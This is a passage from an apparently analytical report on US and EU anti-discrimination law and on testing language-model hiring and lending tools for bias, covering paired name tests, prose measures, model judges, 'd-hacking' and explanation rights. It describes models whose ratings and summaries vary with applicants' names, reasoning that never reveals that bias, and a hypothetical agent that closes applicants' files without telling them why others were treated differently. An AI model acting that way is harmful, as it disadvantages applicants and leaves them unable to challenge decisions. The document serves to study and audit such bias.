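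The writing tool has no threshold to adjust, but the insurer could tell the model not to mention employment gaps, switch to another model, or have the manager read the CVs first. To compare these options, the insurer would have to generate new paragraphs and get new decisions, preferably from managers who had not seen the old paragraphs. Some of the difference in results would come from random variation in the model's output.

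It is also hard for the applicant, who has the burden of proof, to show that the new version is "equally effective" when nobody has measured how effective the old one was. But rewriting an instruction costs almost nothing, so the insurer could hardly reject that alternative as too expensive. An applicant could even propose the old scoring tool as the alternative.

This kind of remedy can work without a score. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes a 2022 federal lawsuit alleging that Meta's algorithms disproportionately showed housing ads for majority-Black areas to Black users and ads for majority-white areas to white users. Meta agreed to add a second algorithm that rebalances who sees the ads. This was possible because a computer can count each time an ad is shown. A computer can also count the hiring agent's interviews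 and closed files, but not the tone of a paragraph.

The same chapter reports a concern that employers will easily defend AI under the business necessity test, because a model trained to predict something legitimate will usually appear job related. That defence is weaker for a general language model, since nobody trained it to predict who will handle insurance claims well.

### What Watson settles

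Disparate impact law does not require a score. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), Clara Watson, a Black employee of a Texas bank, applied for four promotions and lost each one to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgment. The Supreme Court held that the doctrine can apply to subjective decisions as well as standardised tests. Otherwise, an employer with a discriminatory test could escape *Griggs* by adding an interview and leaving the final choice to a supervisor.

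The same reasoning applies to an insurer that replaces its score with a written paragraph. Under Title VII, the insurer can't defend itself by arguing that its system produces free text or that a manager made the final choice. A court can examine the combined process if it rejects one group far more often than another.

Under *Watson*, the applicant must still prove what caused the gap. A plurality wrote that she must isolate the specific practice responsible, and a majority adopted that requirement the following year in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. Congress kept the requirement in 1991 but allowed courts to treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This exception seems to fit a manager who relies on generated paragraphs. The insurer might reply that the parts can be separated, because it stored every paragraph and an expert could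 analyse them. Even if the exception applies, the court would know only that the process as a whole has a disparate impact, not whether the insurer should change the model or retrain the manager.

In one respect, model-written judgments are easier to challenge than those of individual supervisors. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women could not sue as a class, largely because thousands of managers had used their own discretion and no specific practice connected their decisions. If one model with one set of instructions writes about every applicant, that is a common practice. An applicant's lawyers could compare results before and after the insurer introduced the model, or between offices that use it and offices that do not. Experiments that change only the applicant's name can give more direct evidence about the model.

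The vendor may also be sued. In July 2024, a federal judge let a case against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers that used it. A vendor's records are useful because they cover many customers, and a single insurer may have too few vacancies to show a pattern.

Employers could find some support in *Watson* too. The plurality said that employers do not always need formal validation studies, and that standardised tests cannot accurately measure qualities such as tact and good judgment. But it was discussing the judgment of human supervisors. A company can run a language model on thousands of old applications and compare the results with job performance, so a court might reasonably expect more evidence.

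### The federal retreat

Federal agencies have stopped pursuing disparate impact because of a change in policy, not because of these difficulties. The change applies equally to a scoring tool with complete data and an impact ratio of 0.30.

Agencies including the Justice Department and the EEOC maintained in the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law applied to automated systems as it did to other practices. The EEOC had also published advice on how hiring software may cause disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

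The change has gone furthest in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The bureau had already told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to the law firm Venable (*CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Education Department rescinded its own disparate impact rule in July (ABC News, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims by early August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

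In June, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid such results. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated by discarding a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The office would therefore treat disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. On its reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The applicant would have to show from the start of the case that the practice itself caused the gap, and propose an alternative that is clearly as effective and no more costly.

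*Ricci* shows that the pressure on employers is real. But the statute requires the employer to demonstrate "business necessity", and "convenient" is a weak reading of that phrase. The reading would also matter more for language models than for most older practices, because a model can write less warm paragraphs about one group without the insurer or the vendor intending it or knowing about it. If the law only serves to find hidden intent, much of this bias falls outside it. The demand for early proof of causation is also harder to meet when the tool's part in the decision is a paragraph the applicant has never seen.

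The EEOC plans to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines, where the four-fifths rule appears. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. An analysis in the National Law Review gives projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the withdrawal to take effect. The EEOC says that other agencies could still apply the guidelines. New York's impact ratios would also remain in effect, because they are part of the city's own rules.

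### Private suits and state law

Neither the opinion nor the withdrawal changes Title VII itself. According to the EEOC's own regulatory plan, the agency can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Applicants can still sue employers for disparate impact, and state-law claims remain, as the National Law Review pointed out in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Federal law also allows disparate impact claims based on age, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left aside.

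The law on credit is less certain, because the new rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate impact liability. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Another case in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn it, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. When the rule came out, lenders still faced disparate impact liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* noted. An applicant refused a mortgage may therefore have a federal disparate impact claim that is unavailable to someone refused a car loan.

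Some states are moving the other way. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have their own strict rules on lending discrimination, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. California's legislature has also passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement in lending and housing, as Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*.

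A later administration could reverse the agencies' policies, but a court ruling that adopted the constitutional argument would last longer and could also limit private suits and state laws. For now, applicants can sue, but they must find the evidence without federal help. An applicant rejected by the scoring tool in New York may find a published impact ratio to start from, but there may be none for an applicant rejected after a manager read a paragraph about her.

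## Testing written judgments for bias

When a manager rejects someone after reading a model's paragraph about them, the impact ratio cannot separate the model's part in the result from the manager's. A paired test can examine the model alone. The tester submits the same application more than once, changing only a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compares the results. Because the qualifications are identical, a consistent difference must come from that signal. Social scientists have used this method on human decision-makers for at least fifty years, usually calling it a "correspondence experiment".

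A tester can compare two scores by subtracting one from the other. To compare written judgments, the tester must first get numbers by asking the model for a rating as well, measuring features of the prose, or recording what a reader decides after reading it. The choice of method often determines whether the test finds any bias.

### How a paired test works

Suppose an auditor tests a version of the insurer's writing tool that ends each paragraph with "Interview" or "Do not interview". The test has five steps:

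1. Collect realistic applications and remove names, pronouns and other details that reveal the applicant's group.
2. Make one copy of each application for each group, with a name that signals the group.
3. Ask the model which group each applicant seems to belong to, to check that it picks up the signal.
4. Run every copy through the tool with the instructions the insurer really uses.
5. Compare the results for copies of the same application.

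A model might review 200 applications twice, once with names from set A and once with names from set B. If it recommended interviews for 50 applicants under both names, 14 only under the A name and 6 only under the B name, and rejected the other 130 under both, the selection rates would be 32% (64 of 200) for the A names and 28% (56 of 200) for the B names.

Only the 20 applications whose result changed can help the auditor determine whether the model favours one name. Random variation in the model's output also changes some results, but without bias, each change should be equally likely to favour either name. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would then happen about 12% of the time, so this split is weak evidence of bias.

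The impact ratio here is 28/32, or 0.875, which passes the four-fifths rule. But these copies have the same qualifications, whereas real groups of applicants may not, so even a ratio of 0.95 would need an explanation in a large enough paired test.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues ran a paired test on real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. Each of the 801 applications they used included a CV and recorded answers to interview questions. The researchers first calculated impact ratios from GPT-3.5's ratings. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants if only the top rating of 5 counted as selection, but worse if a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise and could not show whether a gap came from the model or from real differences between the applicants.

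The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. They replaced names, titles and pronouns, chose a college at random from three similar Texas universities, and removed references to husbands, wives and ethnic background. When they asked the models for each applicant's race and gender, the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, women received moderately higher ratings than men, and the models generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern remained when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews or told the model to follow EEOC guidelines.

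One objection to these tests is that names also signal class. A name can suggest education, income and citizenship, so a difference in results between two names may not be an effect of race alone. Using many names reduces the influence of any single name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used at least 670 full names for each racial or ethnic group. A larger set of names does not help if most of a group's names share the same association with class.

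The objection limits what a researcher can conclude about the cause, but it is a poor defence for an employer. The insurer has no good reason to prefer one of two otherwise identical applicants because her name suggests richer parents. If names that suggest poverty are more common in one racial group, that preference could also have a disparate impact.

A tool can pass a name test and still discriminate. If the insurer deletes names before the model reads the applications, the two copies are identical and the test will show no bias. Gaebler and colleagues found that deleting names, pronouns and other obvious signals had little effect on the impact ratios for the real applicants, and that models could still infer race and gender from the remaining text. A name test would also miss a penalty for employment gaps, since both copies contain the same gap. The test measures something close to disparate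 treatment, so an auditor still needs impact ratios to check for disparate impact.

### Asking the model for a rating

The simplest way to get a number from a written judgment is to have the model add a rating. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a prose summary of each applicant and several ratings from 1 to 5, but based their main analysis on the overall hiring rating. An auditor can analyse such ratings like any other score to see whether the model's general verdict changes with the applicant's name.

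Comparing scores does not test the text that the manager reads. The writing tool might rate both copies of an application 4 out of 5, but mention "a career break" in one paragraph and "questions about commitment" in the other. A five-point scale is also too coarse to show small differences in the model's assessments.

Keita and colleagues found that a model can treat the same applicant differently in its numbers than in its prose. They made twelve versions of 2,484 CVs, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation for each version. The male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns and a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Every model's average salary estimate was about 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The recommendations for the female versions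 had a larger share of adjectives about warmth and a smaller share about agency (assertiveness).

The researchers then varied the names and the descriptive words separately on 300 CVs. When DeepSeek acted as an ordinary recruiter and the descriptive words were held constant, a male name, title and pronouns raised its salary estimates by 1.5% but had no detectable effect on the share of adjectives about warmth or agency in its prose. A test of those adjectives alone would have missed the salary bias. When GPT-4o-mini acted as a senior HR expert, the male signals had no detectable effect on salary but lowered the share of adjectives about agency by 0.9 percentage points. This was the only significant result among 16 such tests on the prose, so it is weaker evidence than the salary difference.

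This paper appeared in November 2026, but one of the models it used, GPT-3.5, is already retired, and another, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. An employer cannot assume that a newer model has the same biases, or that it has none.

The form of the rating matters too. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs in six formats, including yes-or-no decisions, scores and comparisons between applicants. They found little or no bias from names that signalled race, ethnicity or Indian caste. Scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did, and the results of comparing two CVs depended on which came first.

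Finding no difference in ratings between names therefore means little if the ratings don't reflect differences that ought to matter. An auditor can check this by including some pairs in which one applicant is clearly better qualified. If the model gives both the same rating, the rating is too insensitive to show that names have no effect.

### Measuring the prose

A tester can also analyse the paragraphs themselves, using software to measure their length and sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is) or counting words associated with particular traits. A 2025 systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, describes a study in which GPT-3.5 used more words for assertiveness and achievement in recommendation letters for men than in those for women.

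Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied several of these measures to the records of 617 older people in London. Each record described a person's care needs, and a language model produced a second version with the gender changed. Four models then summarised both versions. Google's Gemma showed significant gender differences, but Meta's Llama 3 showed none on any measure.

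Gemma used the word "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. One man had a "complex medical history", while the woman with the same record had a "medical history". Another summary listed a man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, but the woman's version mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman checked whether the models had invented diagnoses and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks. Gemma's summaries differed mainly because they left out women's conditions.

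Sentiment scores were harder to interpret. Gemma's summaries were more positive about women, but this could lead to women getting less help, because care services depend on need. The scores from the two sentiment programs Rickman used were also barely correlated (0.09). Rickman had rejected a third program because it was itself sensitive to gender, scoring the male and female versions of the original records differently.

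Word counts show more clearly what has changed, but they depend on which words the tester looks for. They can also include words that the tester supplied. In the study by Keita and colleagues, the models often repeated descriptive words from the CVs. When the researchers removed those words from both recommendations in each pair, the differences in warmth and agency shrank sharply.

Averages can also hide large differences between individual paragraphs. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used four models to generate almost a million CV summaries, giving the applicants names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. Average length differed by less than one word between groups, and average sentiment by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But in the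 three open models, changing the name caused large shifts in the wording of the fourth sentence more often than repeating the run with the same name did. GPT-4o-mini showed little of this effect.

In one example, Llama assessed the same applicant for a chief executive's job under two names. Its summary mentioned "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, and "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" when it was a Black man's. Software that measures agency scored the sentence in the first summary 0.08 and the one in the second 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many recruiters would probably see a much smaller difference, so a large gap on such a measure does not prove that a reader would treat the two applicants differently.

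A second language model can act as a judge and grade each paragraph as a whole, which takes account of meaning that word counts miss. Nghiem and colleagues had two models score each applicant's fit from 1 to 10, and recorded how often the score for the same CV varied by at least two points between names:

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The CV itself | 5.4% of CVs | 8.1% |
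| Only the sentence assessing fit | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The full four-sentence summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

*The summaries in this comparison came from Gemma.*

When the judges read only the sentence assessing fit, an applicant's score could depend on her name, but no group did meaningfully better on average, so comparing group averages would have missed the problem. Scores based on the full summaries were about as stable as those based on the CVs, probably because the factual sentences gave the judges something else to rely on. A tool that writes only a one-sentence assessment seems riskier than one that also gives the facts.

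Judges can be biased too. When they read the CVs directly, with the names on them, they consistently scored some racial groups higher. An auditor who uses a judge should at least remove the names first.

### Observing what a reader decides

The most direct measure of bias in a written judgment is what someone does after reading it. Zollo and colleagues simulated this for a social work job. They had GPT-4o write 250 CVs without any details of race, and made four copies of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants respectively. Five small models summarised every copy. Another language model, acting as the hiring manager, read each summary and decided whether to offer an interview.

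The researchers also measured the summaries' quality with ROUGE, a standard score for how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the new text. A larger model had written the references. Every summarising model looked fair on this measure because its average scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of each other. Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a company might have chosen it and reported that no other model was fairer.

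With Llama-2-7B's summaries, however, the simulated manager's interview rate was about five percentage points higher for white applicants than for Black or Hispanic applicants. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap between groups was less than two points.

To check whether the manager was reacting to the names in the summaries, the researchers had Llama-2-7B summarise the CVs without names and added the names afterwards. The manager's decisions were then much less biased, so most of the gap probably came from how Llama-2-7B had written the original summaries.

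The paper includes two summaries of the same CV by another model, Qwen-2. One is for John Harris and the other for Diego Hernandez:

| Measure | John Harris | Diego Hernandez |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Length in characters | 1,009 | 733 |
| Emotional intelligence keywords | 1 | 0 |
| Reliability keywords | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated decision | Interview | No interview |

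Both summaries mention more than ten years of experience and a master's degree from Columbia. Harris's summary calls him "dedicated and compassionate", names two previous jobs and describes his work with homeless people. Hernandez's summary calls him only "dedicated" and omits the job titles, though it mentions a "proven track record". Hernandez's summary scored better on ROUGE, but the simulated manager rejected him.

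A human manager might also have preferred the shorter summary, and a single pair could differ by chance. The evidence of bias is the gap across all 250 CVs, and even a gap of five percentage points is only about a dozen interviews.

Gemma-2-2B also had smaller differences between groups than Llama-2-7B in sentiment, length and keywords for the traits a social worker needs. Zollo and colleagues suggest that a set of measures suited to the job could have helped the company choose the less discriminatory model. That is plausible, but five models are too few to show that such measures generally predict who gets an interview.

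They also say that they did not intend to simulate hiring realistically. Nghiem and colleagues also used language models as judges, and Rickman did not test any readers. Some evidence suggests that people follow biased advice. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI selected the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. But an explicit recommendation probably influences people more than the word "compassionate" does.

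In a test with human readers, each recruiter would see only one version of each paragraph, chosen at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the interview rate from 50% to 45%, researchers would need roughly 1,560 decisions in each of two groups. If each recruiter read forty paragraphs, that would take at least 78 recruiters, and probably more because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Detecting a two-point drop would take about six times as many decisions. Using simulated managers avoids the need to recruit so many people, but the results cannot show how much a real manager would be influenced.

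### Why results change with the context

An employer may try to prevent bias by telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions. In simple tests, the instructions reduced racial and gender gaps almost to zero.

The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Having the models reason in writing before answering removed these gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought bias back. The largest gap in the main results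 was 12 points.

Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Title VII protects white and male applicants too, so the direction of the bias is no defence. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but removing it made little difference. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's group, so searching it would not have helped an auditor.

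Other experiments found different patterns. Zollo and colleagues' simulated manager favoured white applicants, Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men, and Roy and colleagues found little or no bias. These studies used different models, applications and questions, so their results may not contradict one another. The insurer cannot rely on any of them as evidence about its own tool, so it needs to test the tool with its real instructions, job description and company details, and repeat the test when any of these change.

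Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside the model. While processing text, a model represents it as long lists of numbers, called vectors. The researchers averaged the vectors for texts about each of two groups, such as men and women, and used the difference to find a direction that represents gender. They did the same for race. They then changed every vector *v* as follows:

*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

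Here *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along it. The formula moves every applicant to the same neutral point in that direction and leaves the rest of each applicant's vector unchanged.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test on the open models, and usually to below one point. It also worked when a CV signalled race only through membership of a college alumni group. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. But the method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so an insurer using a commercial model over the internet would need the developer to apply it.

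### Choosing a test that the tool will pass

A company can choose among many possible measures of bias. Suppose a biased tool has a 50% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and the company could publish only that result. Zollo and colleagues use the term "d-hacking" (discrimination hacking) for settling on a test that makes an unfair system look fair, and they note that this can happen unintentionally.

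They demonstrated the problem with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Seven language models each wrote 1,000 question templates, such as "Why do you not like GROUP people?" The researchers filled in "women" as the group and put the questions to four chatbots. Over all seven sets, Llama3-8B appeared to have the weakest protection against offensive answers, but on the questions written by Mistral-7B, it looked like the least discriminatory of the four. In another experiment, Gemma-2-9B looked less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2-2B on single questions but did worse in longer conversations.

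A company could do the same with written judgments. Nghiem and colleagues warn that it might audit only the factual sentences in its summaries and ignore the sentence that assesses the applicant. A rejected applicant's expert could search for a measure that makes a fair tool look biased. The best protection is for both sides to agree on the measures before anyone sees the results, and to publish the results for every measure.

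Researchers can also check whether a finding depends on how they chose to analyze the data. Keita and colleagues recalculated the salary gap in 48 ways, for example by excluding very high salaries, and it favored men every time. This makes selective analysis an unlikely explanation for the salary result. But all 48 calculations used salaries, so they provide no evidence about the prose.

New York prescribes a formula for testing scores, which leaves employers less room to choose a measure that favours them. The newer AI policies that Zollo and colleagues reviewed call for bias testing but do not define clear measures for generated text. Regulators could require employers to test the exact text that managers see and to include at least one measure of what readers do with it.

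Cost also limits what outside auditors can test, because they often pay for every query to a commercial model. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer queries to estimate whether a model ranks people more accurately in one group than another. For each group, the auditor calculates the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The auditor then measures unfairness as the difference between the two AUCs.

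The method starts with a small sample of scores from the model. The auditor trains two simpler models that fit those scores, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and one with the smallest. The true gap should lie between those two gaps. The auditor then queries the original model on the cases where the two simpler models disagree most, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

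For a hate speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method needed an average of 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling with fixed proportions from each group. The reduction was smaller when GPT-4.1-mini matched biographies to occupations, from 1,748 queries to 340. The method also requires considerable computing power, which may be a problem for small organisations.

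It would not work directly on the writing tool, because it needs a numerical score, a known correct answer and each person's group. An auditor could use ratings that the model writes beside its paragraphs, but would miss bias that appears only in the prose. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that companies might audit only the measures on which they perform well.

The choice of cases can mislead as much as the choice of measure. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, simulated 20 auditors who each tested the same model on a different set of online comments. When the sets differed greatly, many auditors found a gap in the opposite direction from the true one. Combining the auditors' counts solved this if they were all honest, but adding two auditors who invented their counts could make an unfair model look fair.

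The researchers propose giving less weight to auditors whose counts change suspiciously over time. Their method works on yes-or-no outputs, but an auditor would first have to label each of the insurer's paragraphs as favourable or unfavourable. A dishonest auditor could bias those labels instead of inventing the counts.

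## What a refused person is owed as an explanation

Someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan usually wants to know why, whether the reason is true and whether she can do anything about it. The bias tests in the last two sections compare groups, so they cannot explain a decision about one person. Laws that require explanations are meant to provide these answers, but the most detailed ones come from credit, where a lender can list the factors behind a score.

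### How a lender turns a score into reasons

Suppose a lender scores applicants on four factors and approves anyone with at least 140 of 200 points. It refuses an applicant who has 115:

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Shortfall from maximum | Average among applicants who scored 140 | Shortfall from that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use (share of her limits she has borrowed) | 20 | 75 | 55 | 35 | 15 |
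| Length of credit history | 30 | 50 | 20 | 48 | 18 |
| Recent inquiries by other lenders | 25 | 30 | 5 | 20 | None |
| Income | 40 | 45 | 5 | 37 | None |

The lender ranks the shortfalls (55, 20, 5 and 5 below the maximum) and turns the largest into reason codes, standard phrases naming the factors that lowered a score. It then lists them on an adverse action notice, the statement of specific reasons that a US lender must give a refused applicant. Her notice might list "balances too high compared with credit limits" and "length of credit history".

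Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. The lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It describes two methods for choosing them. The first compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the second compares them with the average for all applicants. Under the first method, her credit history becomes the main reason and her credit use the second reason, so the notice would name the same two factors in a different order.

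The lender does not have to explain to a refused applicant how or why a factor counted against her. It need not tell her that she would have been approved with 25 more points for credit use, so the notice gives her only limited knowledge of what she could change to get a different decision (recourse). But she can check her balances for errors and pay them down.

### Feature attribution

Many lenders use models in which the factors interact, so there are no separate points to rank. Feature attribution methods divide a model's prediction among its inputs. The best known, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory:

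*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that excludes input *i*, and *v*(S) is the model's average prediction given only the inputs in S. The formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that input *i* makes.

For example, high credit use alone might lower a score by 20 points, a short history alone by 10, and both together by 50. If credit use comes first, it accounts for 20 points and the history for 30. If the history comes first, it accounts for 10 and credit use for 40. Averaging the two orders gives 30 points for credit use and 20 for the history, which add up to 50. On a simple scorecard, SHAP gives each factor the applicant's points for that factor minus the average applicant's, so it matches the commentary's comparison with all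 applicants.

SHAP is much less useful for the insurer's writing tool, because it divides a number among the inputs and the tool produces a paragraph. An analyst could choose the probability that the model writes "questions" after "raises some", but this would explain only one word of the assessment. The inputs are also a problem, because each word in a 600-word CV may be a separate input, while the gap in employment appears only when two dates are compared. The applicant would receive hundreds of small values for words such as "to" and "2023", and could do nothing with them.

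An analyst can get a more useful answer by treating a whole passage as one input. If the tool ends each paragraph with a verdict, the analyst could run the CV 100 times with the gap and 100 times with the dates changed to remove it. If the model wrote "Interview" 40 times with the gap and 64 times without it, the applicant could understand that result. But the insurer still would not know how much the gap mattered to the manager who read the original paragraph.

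### Loan refusals based on a written memo

Regulation B covers refusals based on human judgment as well as scores, so a lender that replaces its scorecard with written judgments must still give reasons. If a loan officer makes the decision, the regulation's commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors in the applicant's record that the officer reviewed.

A language model might write in a memo about a loan applicant, "Steady income, but heavy card use suggests limited financial discipline." An officer who refuses the loan after reading the memo could give "heavy card use" as the reason, which is specific and easy to check. "Limited financial discipline" is a poor reason because it is a conclusion about the applicant's character. If the officer read only the memo, it is debatable whether she reviewed the applicant's record. The lender can truthfully say what the officer read, but it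 may not know why the model emphasised card use over income.

An agent that handles loan applications could turn people away without ever issuing a refusal. Regulation B lets a lender respond to an incomplete application with a written notice that lists the missing information, sets a reasonable deadline and warns that it will otherwise stop considering the application. If the applicant does not reply in time, the lender owes her no further notice. An agent could send this notice and close the file when the deadline passed. The applicant would know what was missing, but she would not learn that the agent had approved someone else without asking for the same document.

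### The EU's right to "meaningful information"

When a company makes an automated decision under Article 22, the GDPR gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too weak.

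The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

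The insurer's scoring tool easily meets this standard, because its formula shows how much the gap lowered the applicant's score and what she would have scored without it.

For the writing tool, the insurer can disclose the model's instructions, the documents it received and the paragraph it wrote. These describe the procedure, but not the principles that led the model from an eighteen-month gap to doubts about commitment. An instruction to "assess reliability" does not establish those principles, because the model may have relied on something else. The court's suggestion about different data is more practical, since the insurer can change the gap and run the tool again. The results vary between runs, so an accurate answer would be a probability.

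The ruling does not settle what happens if nobody has the information. Dun & Bradstreet wanted to keep its method secret, whereas the insurer may be unable to explain a commercial model, and so may the model's developer. The word "actually" suggests that a plausible guess would not be enough. A court could conclude that a company should not make decisions with a system it cannot explain, but that would go further than the judgment.

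Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right for people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output. They will be able to ask the organisation using the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right depends on the list of high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to have much effect before the duties for those systems begin in December 2027.

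The right in Article 86 suits the writing tool better because it does not require a fully automated decision, and it concerns the decision more than the model's calculations. The insurer could explain that software summarised the application, that the manager read only the summary and that she preferred applicants without a career break. This explanation might satisfy Article 86 even if it left out why the software mentioned the break. For the agent, the insurer would have to say that software closed the file after an email went unanswered. The main elements of the decision should arguably include the choice to send that email, but Article 86 does not list what counts as an element.

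### Colorado's description within 30 days

Colorado's act requires an employer to describe an adverse decision, and the system's role in it, in plain language within 30 days, but does not expressly require it to give the principal reasons. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) added that requirement and many others. In its guide *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips described the proposals as going well beyond the statute. The department revised the draft in October.

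Like Regulation B, the August draft rejected explanations that refer only to internal policies. Otherwise, it required little specificity. "Credit score and length of employment" would be enough, as would "health condition information", which does not tell a person which condition mattered.

Its rule on inferences was more demanding and fits written judgments well. If an inference was one of the main reasons, the employer had to identify it and the personal data behind it. In one of the Colorado Department of Law's examples, an employer rejects someone because of inferences about socioeconomic status drawn from work history and location, and must say so. Under this rule, the insurer would have to write something like "We inferred doubts about your commitment from an eighteen-month gap between jobs" instead of just "employment history". That is more informative than a reason code, and many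 employers would probably be reluctant to put it in a letter.

The insurer would also have to know that this was true. Under the draft, an employer must be able to accurately explain the principal reasons for the system's influence. The draft also asks developers to include instructions, where appropriate, for working out the main factors behind an output. Read strictly, these provisions would prevent an employer from letting a language model materially influence hiring unless someone could establish why it wrote what it did. A more lenient regulator might accept the sentence about commitment as the inference and the gap it mentions as the underlying data.

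The draft also covered the file the agent closed. If an employer rejected an applicant because of incomplete information, it had to say so and specify what was missing. But it did not have to accept the missing information unless the applicant asked for human review. The insurer could write, "We closed your application because you did not explain the gap in your employment." That would be accurate but would not explain why the agent never asked the second applicant, who had the same gap, about it. If the difference came from a random draw, the full explanation is that the agent asked one applicant and not the other by chance, which no standard reason covers.

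Lenders have an easier task because, under the Colorado General Assembly's act, a federal adverse action notice is enough if it also contains the information Colorado requires.

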